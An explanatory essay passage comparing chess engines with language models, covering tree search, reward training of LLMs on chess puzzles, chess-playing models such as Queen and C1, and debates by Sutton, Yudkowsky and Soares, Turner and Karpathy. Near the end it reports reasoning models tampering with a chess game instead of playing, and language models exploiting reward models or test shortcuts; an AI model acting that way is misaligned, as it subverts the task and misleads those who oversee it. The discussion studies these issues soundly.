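DeepSeek reports two main difficulties with tree search. First, a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, while a language model chooses each token from many thousands and may write thousands of tokens in one answer. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each point in the tree, but the search then sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. Second, the value model was hard to train, and its errors affected the whole search because it guided every step. DeepSeek concluded that tree search can help a finished model that has a good value model, but that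 using it to keep improving a model remains difficult. It added that its failure does not show that the method cannot work.

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a tree search on a single maths problem that estimated the value of each partial solution by generating complete answers from it. One tree took up to 20 million tokens and cost about $100. The search kept abandoning partial solutions it had given the highest possible value, probably because its exploration bonus was too strong.

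*DeepSearch* (2025) shrinks the search tree by treating 256 tokens as one step, which limits a solution to about 64 steps but leaves the search fewer places to change direction. It uses the search during training on problems with checkable answers, so tree search can be part of reward training for language models, even though DeepSeek abandoned it while developing R1.

### Reasoning in text as a form of search

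A language model can also examine alternatives without a separate search program. During R1-Zero's training, its answers grew longer, and it more often checked its work, returned to earlier steps and tried other approaches. At one stage it began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering. The reward depended on the final answer and the format, so these habits probably spread because answers with them were right more often.

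The program still picks each token by its probability. But once the model has written that an approach leads to a contradiction, that statement becomes part of its input and makes a change of approach more likely. The model therefore compares approaches in the text it writes, over many tokens, rather than in the rule that picks each token. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) made the similarity to search explicit by training models to write out a tree of possible chess continuations before choosing a move.

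The finished R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning on problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, and solved 61.8% of them. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally answered without long reasoning, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. The models differ in other ways, so length does not explain the whole gap. GPT-4o's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose only from 9.3% to 13.4% when the most common of 64 separate answers was used, compared with 79.8% for a single answer from R1. DeepSeek argues that this is because separate answers can't build on or correct one another.

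Reasoning in text is much less systematic than AlphaZero's search. No program records how often the model has tried each approach or what it found, and the model can stay with a wrong idea until it reaches its length limit. On AIME 2024, R1 found the right answer at least once in 64 attempts for 90% of the problems, about 10 percentage points above its average accuracy on a single attempt. Taking its most common answer to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%, so R1 benefited from having its answers compared outside the model.

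## Language models trained to play good chess

Since 2025, several teams have trained language models to choose chess moves that are good as well as likely. Chess suits this work because an engine can score any move a model might play. The experiments show that reward training helps, but how much depends heavily on how much chess the model learned beforehand. The strongest of these models, Queen, had no reward training. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) report in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* that it reached almost the level of a typical grandmaster by imitating analyses improved by search and checked by Stockfish.

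### Rewarding the best move or every move

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained three general language models on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. Two of the models were from the Qwen2.5 family and one was from Llama 3.1, and they had 3 to 8 billion weights. Each prompt gave the position in FEN and a list of the legal moves, and the model wrote out its reasoning and then a move. The team used GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, to adjust the weights based on rewards.

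The team compared two rewards for playing move a in position s:

- best move only: reward = 1 if a is the puzzle's solution, otherwise 0
- every move: reward = Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) is the chance of winning after the move, from 0 to 1, as estimated by DeepMind's largest action-value network. In both cases, training also rewarded the model for using the required format and writing in English.

Suppose moves A, B and C have winning chances of 48%, 55% and 41%. The first reward gives 1 for B and 0 for the others, while the second gives 0.48 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.41 for C. If the model plays A in six of eight answers and C in the other two, the first reward is 0 every time, so the model learns nothing about the moves from GRPO. Under the second reward, each A gets an advantage of +0.58 and each C gets −1.73, so the model learns to prefer A to C even though it never tried B, the best move.

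GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so these advantages would be the same if A won 90% of the time and C won 20%. When a model tries only two different moves, it learns which is better but not by how much.

The value-based reward, which scores every move, generally worked better than the best-move reward. With the best-move reward, the smaller Qwen model and the Llama model did not improve. The value-based reward also beat supervised training on the puzzle solutions, but every model levelled off at about 25–30% of puzzles solved. Hwang and colleagues cite 66.5% for a model rated around 1800, a figure that matches DeepMind's result for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on a different set of puzzles.

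### Why the gains stopped

To test whether the models needed better examples of how to reason about chess, the team collected 1,000 explanations written by OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, and trained two of the models to imitate them before reward training. The models then wrote much more thorough analyses, but their accuracy levelled off at about the same point as before. The Llama model ended up worse than it had without the explanations.

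The team then tested how well the original models understood the game. In one task, the models were given a position and one to five legal moves, and had to write the resulting position in FEN. All six models, including versions tuned to follow instructions, scored 0%. In another task, they had to choose the better of two moves. The instruction-tuned versions were right 52% to 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

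Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models' pretraining included much worked mathematics but too little chess for reinforcement learning to build on. The test results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Writing a FEN string is a strict test, since one wrong character probably spoils the answer, and the team did not try adding more chess to the pretraining.

### Rebuilding the whole process in chess

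Shen and colleagues could vary the pretraining because they trained their own models, with 5 million to 1 billion weights, on nothing but chess. The models went through three stages, which copy the usual training of a language model that reasons:

1. **Prediction.** The model learns to predict the next token in human games from Lichess. Each move takes four tokens: the piece, its starting square, its landing square and a flag for special cases such as check.
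2. **Reasoning examples.** For each puzzle, a pretrained model proposes several ways the game might continue. A program arranges them as a tree, writes out the branches one after another and finishes with the best line. The model learns to write such examples.
3. **Reward.** The model solves puzzles by writing out a tree and then playing its moves. It earns 1 if every move matches the solution, and 0 otherwise.

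The reasoning consists only of chess moves, with no words or estimates of winning chances. The reward is stricter than the best-move reward that failed for two of the three general models, because the model gets no reward if any move in the solution is wrong. Training with it still improved accuracy substantially in every run. A simple right-or-wrong reward can therefore work in chess if the model is already good enough to earn it sometimes.

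### How pretraining predicts the gain from reward

The team compared 36 combinations of pretraining and reward training and summarised the results with a formula:

score = f(L) + g(N,T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

The score is the share of medium-difficulty puzzles that the model solves in one attempt. L is the model's prediction loss on new human games after the first stage, N is its number of weights and T is the number of tokens it read. C is the computation spent on reward training, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term, f(L), is the score when C equals C_ref, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. For example, if f(L) were 40% and g were 6 percentage points, the model would score 34% with a tenth of the reference computation.

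Models that predicted human moves better almost always solved more puzzles after reward training. The rank correlation between lower prediction loss and higher puzzle score (1 would mean identical orderings) was 0.93 after a small amount of reward training and 0.99 after the largest amount. Prediction loss was a better guide to the score after long reward training than to the score before it. Models that had read more games improved faster, with g rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. The number of weights had a smaller effect.

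Learning to predict human moves, including mistakes, prepares a model to find winning moves, probably because both tasks require it to track the pieces and detect threats. Maia-2, for instance, detected threats internally even when it was predicting weak players' blunders.

Reward training therefore could not make up for too little pretraining, but the best share of computation to give it rose as total computation grew, from 5% to 32% for models with 20 million weights. The formula applies only while scores are still rising. Near the top of an easy test, the gains shrink however much pretraining a model has had.

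The team found the same pattern in mathematics. They stopped pretraining a model with 1 billion weights at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens, then gave each version the same further training. The versions with more pretraining scored higher and improved faster. This supports Hwang and colleagues' explanation, although the evidence from ordinary text comes from a single model.

### What reward does to individual moves

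Reward training might simply make a model more confident in the moves it already prefers. In that case, the new probabilities would be a power of the old ones:

p_new(a) ∝ p_old(a)^α

With α = 2, this is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which raised the probability of move A from 60% to 78% in the three-move example. A remains the most likely move however large α is, so this kind of change cannot correct a model that prefers the wrong move.

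Shen and colleagues found that α was above 1 on average, so the models became more confident. But the formula fitted only moderately well, and the best-fitting α varied widely between positions. The team therefore tracked what happened to the right move in puzzles the models had not trained on.

| Change during reward training | Where it was common |
|---|---|
| The right move was already among the top three and became more likely | Easy puzzles |
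| The right move had a probability below 5% and rose into the top three | Hard puzzles |
| The right move stayed outside the top three, and the model's wrong favourite became more likely | Hard puzzles |

Training with reward can make a rare move more likely only if the model sometimes tries it. In 16 attempts, a move with a probability of 3% appears at least once about 39% of the time, while a move with a probability of 0.01% appears less than one time in 600. Miłosz and colleagues gave a Leela network further training with reward and found that it corrected no mistakes where the right move had started with a probability below 5%. Their test was harder to pass because the right move had to become the first choice, not just one of the top three. Their network was also already much stronger, so its remaining mistakes were probably harder to correct.

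Rewarding correct solutions can also strengthen wrong moves, because what a model learns from one puzzle affects its choices in others. For example, if giving check earns reward in many puzzles, the model might also give check in puzzles where it is the wrong move. The team did not test this explanation.

These opposite effects help explain why reward training improved the models' first attempts much more than their chances of finding the solution in several attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of two puzzles on a single attempt. It then has an 81% chance of solving each one within 16 attempts. If training raises one single-attempt chance to 90% and lowers the other to 1%, the average rises from 10% to about 46%, but the average chance of solving a puzzle within 16 attempts falls to 57%. In the larger models, accuracy over 16 attempts barely changed during reward training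 and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining was often a better way to raise it.

The models also included more alternatives in the trees they wrote, but did not follow those alternatives further ahead. They proposed better moves for both sides and more often chose the best one they had considered, but still struggled to find lines longer than five moves.

### C1: engine lines put into words

C1, a model with 4 billion weights, learned chess from written explanations before its reward training. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Stockfish to find the best line in each of about 39,000 puzzles. They then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash explain how to reach each answer as if it had not been given the answer. To make C1, they trained a general Qwen model, which had solved almost no puzzles, to imitate these explanations.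 They then trained it on new puzzles with a reward of 1 for the right first move.

| Puzzles solved | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Expert | All 900 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 51% | 30% | 30% | 26% | 40.9% |
| After reward | 65% | 39% | 39% | 22% | 48.1% |

Most of C1's ability therefore came from imitation. The drop on expert puzzles could be chance, since it was four puzzles out of 100, but Tang and colleagues suspect that the written explanations are less reliable for hard positions. Reward training on mainly hard puzzles raised overall accuracy by only 1.1 points instead of 7.2.

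The team also tried giving half the reward for a move that had only the right starting square or only the right landing square. Overall accuracy then fell to 39.3%, slightly below the level before reward training. Hwang and colleagues had found that partial rewards helped, but their rewards measured how good each move was. A half reward for one correct square can go to a bad move, such as one that takes the queen from the right square to one where it is lost.

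### Queen: a language model connected to Leela

To build Queen, Bhaskar and colleagues connected SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion weights, to a Leela network with 240 million weights that already had chess knowledge. Leela's network processes the position, and extra layers let the language model use the numbers Leela computes for each square. These numbers come from many of Leela's layers, so the language model can use intermediate results as well as the final ones.

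The team first trained only the connections and new tokens for squares and pieces, leaving both original networks unchanged. The training consisted of questions that a program could answer, such as which piece stands on a square or which moves are legal. Some questions were about the position after up to eight moves. The model correctly answered 99.97% of new questions about where the pieces would then stand and 96% of questions about moves and attacks in those positions.

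Next, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol wrote analyses of 15,000 positions. The team kept the 8,602 whose recommended move was legal and lowered the player's winning chances by no more than 10 percentage points, then trained the model to write similar analyses. The model's estimated rating at this stage was 1782.

### Teaching Queen the results of its own searches

The model then went through seven rounds of improvement. In each round, the team used about 400,000 positions from human games, puzzles and the model's own games against Stockfish. For each position:

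1. The model names three promising moves. If Stockfish rates all three as mistakes, its own choice replaces the worst.
2. The model analyses the position after each of the three moves.
3. If one of these analyses recommends a mistake, the program goes to that position and starts again from there. It gives up after five attempts.
4. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, combines the three analyses into one analysis of the starting position. It must recommend the move that leaves the opponent with the worst evaluation.
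5. Stockfish compares the new main line with the model's original one at the first move where they differ. The program keeps the new analysis only if its move there is better.

The model then learned to reproduce the remaining analyses, usually about 250,000 per round, by ordinary next-token prediction.

The rule in the fourth step comes from reinforcement learning, where it is called a Bellman update:

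V(s) = max over a of (1 − V(s′))

V(s′) is the opponent's expected score after move a. Queen's training passes back both the explanation and the evaluation, but the evaluation in the finished text is Stockfish's.

This training is filtered imitation of a search, not reward training. Reward training makes poor answers less likely, but here the program discards them. The method resembles the training of AlphaZero's policy output, except that Queen's training uses Stockfish, rather than values learned from game results, to decide which analyses are worth learning. The training does not use the results of Queen's games.

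### From 1782 to 2697

Over the seven rounds, the model's rating went from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. Bhaskar and colleagues based each rating on 32 games against eight chess engines, so any of them could easily be off by 100 points. The fall to 2434 may therefore be due to chance, but the total gain of 915 points is far too large for that.

The team tested other language models the same way. They also gave each model 1,000 tactical puzzles and counted how often its first move lost less than 10 percentage points of winning chances.

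| Language model | Estimated rating | First moves that were not mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2697 | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 53.5% |
| C1 | 514 | 43.2% |

On the same scale, which approximates Lichess ratings, the median grandmaster is rated 2730. C1 lost all 32 of its games, so its rating of 514 is nominal and doesn't show how weak it is. It had trained only on puzzles, and in ordinary positions it avoided a mistake only 39% of the time.

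The training did not require a frontier model's explanations. In another version, the team replaced GPT-5.6-Sol's analyses with text that a program assembled from Stockfish's old handwritten features, such as king safety and pawn structure. This version started at 2115. After three rounds it reached 2497, compared with 2346 for Queen.

### How much Queen depends on Leela

To measure what Leela contributes, the team trained a version without it, which received a written list of the pieces and their squares. This version learned from the same kinds of questions and from GPT-5.6-Sol's analyses. Its rating was 514, the figure for losing every game, and it avoided a mistake in 9.7% of the puzzles. Another version kept Leela but skipped the questions. It was also rated 514 and avoided a mistake in 1.3% of the puzzles, so the language model could not use Leela's knowledge without first training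 on the questions.

Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026) compares the 514 rating of the version without Leela with Queen's final rating of 2697. The team tested that version before the seven rounds of improvement, so the fair comparison is with Queen's rating at that stage, 1782. Nobody has shown how strong the version without Leela would have become after the same seven rounds, but it would have started badly because it rarely suggested a good move.

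The Leela network plays better on its own, with a rating of 2987 according to Novaknown. Connecting it to a language model added explanations but lowered the rating by about 290 points.

Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether Queen just repeats Leela's choice and then justifies it. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, Queen chose a different move from Leela 54% of the time. This suggests that Queen does more than copy, but the choice hardly matters in such positions. The test did not include positions with only one good move, where copying Leela would help most.

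Queen's explanations are weaker than its moves. When GPT-5.6-Sol rated how accurately each model used chess ideas such as forks and pins, Queen scored 2.76 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6-Sol itself. A model may favour its own writing, but Queen's predicted lines show a similar pattern. The whole line was free of mistakes in 68.8% of the puzzles, only slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 66.9%, although Queen led by 9 points on first moves. The written analysis may therefore not fully explain how Queen chooses its moves.

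### How well general models play in late 2026

General language models have also become much better at chess without an attached chess network. The leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* estimates their strength from games against each other and against engines with known ratings. These are some of its results from early December 2026, with the reasoning setting in brackets.

| Model | Rating | 95% range | Games |
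|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 2124 | 1845–2403 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (high) | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 |

Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 came out in October or November, so they have played few games. Carbon's rating corresponds to roughly 2130 on FIDE's scale, the level of a strong club player. The rating ranges overlap so much that the order of the top three is uncertain.

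Ratings also differ between tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating is almost the same here as in Bhaskar and colleagues' test, but GPT-5.6-Sol's is nearly 500 points lower here. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led another chess leaderboard with a rating of only 1869, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. The tests use different opponents and prompts, which may explain the differences.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) provides a separate check, using 100 positions that each have one best move. A program generated new positions so that models could not have seen the answers in training. Five people each tried 20 of the puzzles, and the two best, rated 2400 and 2035, both solved 75% of theirs. No model reached 40% when Epoch AI published the test in December 2025. Stronger models have appeared since, and Epoch AI retested the models on a revised version in October 2026.

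Much of the general models' strength comes from the reasoning they write before each move. On the leaderboard, Gemini 3 Flash is rated 1866 with medium reasoning and 328 with minimal reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 is rated 1010 with high reasoning and 175 without any. More reasoning does not always help. GPT-5.5 is rated 103 without reasoning, 523 with low reasoning and 378 with high.

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is still the highest-rated model that doesn't reason before it moves, more than three years after its release. Newer models do better when they reason, which could be due to more chess in their pretraining, reward training on chess or better general reasoning. The ratings cannot distinguish between these causes.

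## What has been argued from chess engines about language models

People have used game-playing programs as evidence for very different claims about language models. Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, uses them to argue that predicting human text is the wrong way to build intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would kill everyone, use them to argue that training a system to succeed gives it something like desires. Most of these arguments are partly right about the programs, but they are weaker when applied to language models because they rely on features of chess that many of a language model's tasks lack.

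### Copying people and learning from results

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating people is enough for competent work but probably not for superhuman ability in many important fields. David Silver was the first author of the AlphaGo and AlphaZero papers. A model cannot copy theorems and technologies that people have yet to discover. Silver and Sutton expect human ratings to limit models too, because raters judge an answer before anyone has tried it and give no credit for a good idea they fail to appreciate. Their alternative is a "grounded" reward, which measures consequences. For example, an AI language tutor's reward would depend on its students' exam results instead of an expert's opinion of its lessons.

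Silver and Sutton illustrate the limit with history. A system that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one that learned from people 300 years ago might have explained it by Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and copying people does not by itself include such tests.

AlphaGo Zero supports this argument, since it taught itself and beat a program trained on human games. Silver and Sutton also cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaProof started from human examples, about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated 100 million more through trial and error with a proof checker.

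Sutton went further in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, arguing that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. In his view, it also has no goal, because predicting a word does not change the world, and without a goal no answer is better than another. Reinforcement learning provides a standard because the right action is the one that brings reward. He made an exception for mathematics, where a model can have the goal of finding a proof.

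Chess records blur the distinction between what to say and what will happen, because a model that predicts a whole record has to predict the opponent's replies as well as its own moves, and the opponent is part of its world. Sutton also objects that a language model does not learn from a wrong prediction. As Patel pointed out, a model can change its approach within a single answer, but its weights stay the same. The weights of AlphaZero and Stockfish also stay the same once training ends, and KataGo's network did not change however often it lost to the ring attack. So the lack of learning during use is no reason to rank these engines above language models.

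Patel replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. He called imitation a kind of reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token.

That comparison is loose. Suppose people play moves A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and a program is trained to match their moves without using the result of the game. Prediction training would keep all three moves. Training with a reward of 1 for each match would push the program towards playing only A, because always playing A matches the human's move 60% of the time, while sampling at the human frequencies matches it 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time.

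The chess experiments support Patel's practical point much better. Hwang and colleagues trained general models that had been exposed to too little chess, and the models soon stopped improving. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, models that had been trained on more human games improved more when trained with rewards.

Sutton had already answered this point in the interview by citing *The Bitter Lesson*, his 2019 essay, which argues that methods that use ever more computation overtake those built on human knowledge. Sutton said that starting from human knowledge need not do harm, but that in practice researchers become attached to it and lose to others who do without it. Go followed this pattern when AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo, but language models have not followed it so far. Shen and colleagues write that their reward training always starts from a pretrained model. In a later interview,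 Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

Predicting people also does not limit a system to human ability. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the example of a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote "2021, 43, 47" could multiply 43 by 47, but a model predicting what follows "2021" has to factor it. Factoring is harder, and with much larger primes no person could do it.

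Chess shows why such ability may remain hidden. In many positions where Maia-2 predicted a blunder, it had most of the information it needed to find the best move. A predictor may therefore need more skill than the people it predicts, but its output will still resemble theirs unless something, such as a low sampling temperature or training with a reward, changes how it chooses that output.

### Acting as if it wants to win

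In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares describe Stockfish as "wanting" to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and exploits its opponent's weaknesses. They build on this example to claim that training a mind to succeed also trains it to want. Kraus quotes both the passage and the claim in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review of the book.

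In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares define wanting as behaviour that reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes. This definition does not require a machine to have feelings. In the supplement's *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, they note that Deep Blue behaved as though it wanted to win, without any passion for chess.

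They expect the same behaviour from other systems because hard problems require it. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* gives the example of an AI that cures ageing, which would probably have to persist after failures, decide what it needed to learn and run its own experiments. Training that produced such an AI would therefore make it persistent, though perhaps in pursuit of a different goal. Similarly, humans evolved separate desires, such as for hot meals and attractive mates, instead of a single desire for descendants, and later invented birth control. Soares had made a similar case in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, which says that the AI of the time lacked want-like behaviour, except in chess.

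Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) objects that a computer only follows instructions, and that its goal-oriented behaviour comes from its training and is not evidence of independent agency. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept most of this, since they define wanting by behaviour and say that training produces it. A stronger objection would be that the behaviour does not extend beyond the task the computer was trained on.

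*Chess bots do not have goals* makes that objection. A chess program does not seek out more games to win, protest when its opponent makes an illegal move, or bait weak players into mistakes. Assuming that it is trying to win predicts its choices very well, but only when those choices are legal chess moves. Many different goals would lead to the same moves on the board but different actions elsewhere, and chess training does not select among them.

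The essay is wrong to suggest that no game program adapts to its opponent. Deep Blue adjusted its score for a draw to suit the opponent, and the adversary that beat KataGo won almost entirely by luring it into mistakes. But Deep Blue's designers had built in that adjustment, and the adversary's training had rewarded it for beating KataGo in particular. Both cases fit the essay's main point, that such behaviour extends only as far as design or training takes it.

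A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares heads, replied in the comments that the chess example is meant only to show that a machine can pursue one result through a long series of decisions better than people can. The staff member also argued that chess programs are safe because they can only output moves, not because they lack goals.

If wanting is a kind of behaviour, it comes in degrees, and some strong programs show it only intermittently. DeepMind's action-value network sometimes switched between winning plans until it lost its advantage, and GPT-3.5 replied to a joke opening with one of its own. Programs can therefore win many games without pursuing a win as steadily as Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Stockfish is much stronger and comes much closer to their description, as their argument would predict.

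The argument also does not depend on reward training, since Queen became a very strong player without it. If systems that succeed at hard tasks come to behave as if they want things, they should do so whichever kind of training they had.

Kraus doubts the comparison with evolution because AI developers can pause training, test the results and make changes, which no engineer could do with evolution. KataGo's history suggests that such corrections help but may not be enough, since adapted attacks still beat the retrained versions.

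### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that if training does give a system an aim, that aim is unlikely to be reward itself, though reward is the obvious candidate. Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward when it can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both.

In Turner's example, a person trains an AI to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button each time it succeeds. Each press strengthens the calculations that led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the AI discovers what the button does and could press it itself. But the presses so far have trained it to base its decisions on rubbish, without making the button its aim. If it pressed the button, it would only learn to press it more often.

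Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for collecting a lot of reward. Suppose the AI makes eight successful attempts, four because it has noticed rubbish and four because it expects someone to press the button. Under GRPO, every attempt earns the average reward, so every advantage is zero and training favours neither motive.

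AlphaGo's reward training worked much as Turner describes, since the result of each game changed the policy's weights but was never an input to the policy. AlphaZero differs because its search compares estimates of the final reward before each move. Turner limits the argument to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly, so the argument does not cover AlphaZero's kind of planning.

AlphaZero is not a clear counterexample, though. No legal move can separate the reward from the win, so its games cannot show which it would choose. Leela's network is a looser parallel to Turner's argument. It seemed to prefer safe moves, which usually accompany winning, and this sometimes made it reject a winning sacrifice.

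Language models raise a problem that Turner had not yet analysed in 2022. The AI in the example learned about rubbish before it learned about the button. Pretraining, however, exposes a language model to a great deal of text about reward, so the model may have thoughts about reward before reward training begins. That training will strengthen those thoughts if they lead to high-scoring answers. The KL-penalty result gives the ideal probability of each answer but not the reason behind it, so it does not settle whether a model aims at reward. Training may also reinforce a shortcut for passing a test without making reward an aim, so a model's use of such a shortcut does not settle the question either.

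### Imitating people and exploiting them

Turner quotes Steven Byrnes criticising experts who talk as if such agents plan to maximise future reward. Byrnes also distinguishes between systems that imitate people and systems that learn from how people respond. For example, a Go program could train by playing against hired online workers. Their moves would affect what it learns, but it would not copy them, take their advice or do what they want. It would learn to exploit the weaknesses in their play, perhaps with strategies they would never have thought of.

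Maia and the adversary that beat KataGo show the same contrast. Both programs learned a great deal about other players, but only Maia came to play like the players it learned from. Maia learned to repeat people's typical mistakes, while the adversary learned to provoke KataGo's.

If this carries over to language models, imitation would give a model the aims that people show in their writing, while reward training would give it whichever aims helped it earn reward. Raters choose the answers they want, so the reward reflects their wishes, whereas a Go program earns reward by defeating its opponent. But raters may also choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, and training then reinforces answers that only seem to meet their wishes.

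Most current models have had both kinds of training, and their behaviour is most informative when the two would lead to different choices. GPT-3.5's reply to the joke opening is an example, because it was a good prediction but a bad move.

### Ratings in place of results

AlphaGo needed no human raters because the rules of Go determine who has won. In *RLHF is just barely RL*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2024) imagines training it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead. Developers would have shown people pairs of Go boards and asked which they liked better. Karpathy thinks AlphaGo would not have worked nearly as well. In a passage that Willison quotes, he calls a language model's reward model a "vibe check" because it predicts what raters tend to like, not whether an answer solves the problem. He adds that long training against the reward model fails because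 the language model soon learns to exploit it.

Comparing boards can work for some purposes, as Tesauro's comparison training did for backgammon. The risk of choosing a bad option grows when a system tries many options and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a reward model scores 99% of bad answers correctly but scores the other 1% above every good answer. The chance that at least one bad answer outscores every good one is about 10% among 10 different bad answers and 63% among 100.

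Exact results do not prevent every error of this kind, as KataGo's losses showed. But KataGo's error was in its own estimates. The result of each game was still correct, so games that reached the positions it misjudged could expose the error. When the reward itself is wrong, further training on it reinforces the error.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes a more systematic error. Reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. In chess, winning is the end and capturing pieces is a means. A program might earn 1 point for a win and 0.05 for each pawn's worth of material it captures. Suppose it could either checkmate at once or first take a queen, worth nine pawns, and risk losing the game. Taking the queen would earn 0.45 plus the chance of still winning, so the program would give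 up a guaranteed win whenever that chance was above 55%. AlphaZero was rewarded only for the game's result, so it had no such incentive to capture pieces.

Karpathy also wrote in August 2024 that nobody had convincingly demonstrated "actual RL" on a production language model in an open domain. DeepSeek-R1 appeared five months later. Its training rewarded correct mathematics and working code, a signal close to the result of a game but available only where a program could check the answer. Karpathy's own examples, summarising an article and answering a slightly ambiguous question, still have no comparable check. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning* reports that he still doubted reward functions after reasoning models had improved.

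Mathematics with checkable answers therefore falls between chess and ordinary requests, and it does so in other respects too.

| | Chess | Mathematics with checkable answers | Advice to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | Result of the game | Check of the answer | Ratings or a reward model |
| Possible actions | About 30 legal moves | Any text | Any text, sometimes with tools |
| Consequences of an action | Fixed by the rules | Mostly fixed by logic | Uncertain and often delayed |
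| Other people involved | One opponent | None | Many users |

### Legal moves and open-ended action

AlphaZero could learn from random moves from the start because some games between two random players end in checkmate, which produces a winner and a loser. Random text almost never earns a reward. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and only one ten-token answer is right, a model that writes at random has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing it. By comparison, R1-Zero wrote about 5 million answers during its entire training. Shen and colleagues argue that learning from experience alone is not yet practical for language models because the number of possible actions is huge and rewards are rare. This is a serious obstacle to copying AlphaZero's method directly, but less so to Silver and Sutton's wider proposal, because a pretrained model already gets some answers right.

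More possible actions also give a system more ways to go wrong. DeepMind's action-value network almost always chose an illegal move when it had no list of legal ones, and nobody can give a language model a complete list of acceptable answers.

The staff member who replied to *Chess bots do not have goals* attributed the safety of chess programs to the same difference. A developer can list every move an engine could output and confirm that none is dangerous, but cannot do this for all the text a general model might write. The essay's author answered that the narrowness of the training matters more. A language model could become good at chess without developing a desire to win, since chess training would not reward such a desire outside chess. Both points seem right, because the available outputs limit what a system can do, and its training affects which outputs it chooses.

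Reasoning models told to beat a strong chess engine have sometimes tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. An ordinary engine against the same opponent could only have played on and lost. The models' behaviour fits Yudkowsky and Soares's description of a system that finds its way around obstacles. It does not show that the models valued winning for its own sake, because they had been told to win.

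### A perfect simulator and an unknown world

AlphaZero could play about 1,360 training games a second because the rules of chess specify the exact result of every move, which lets a computer simulate the whole game. Medical treatments cannot be tested anywhere near that fast. Silver and Sutton accept that AlphaZero and similar systems did not progress from closed problems with a precise reward to open-ended ones. They also suggest that the slowness of real experiments might limit how fast AI could improve itself.

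Their solution is for a system to learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions. A health assistant might predict how a user's heart rate and sleep would change if it recommended a gym or a podcast, then compare the two. Such predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go. A model that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all of 20 steps right only 36% of the time. AlphaZero's search always works out correctly which position a move leads to, so it makes errors only in valuing positions.

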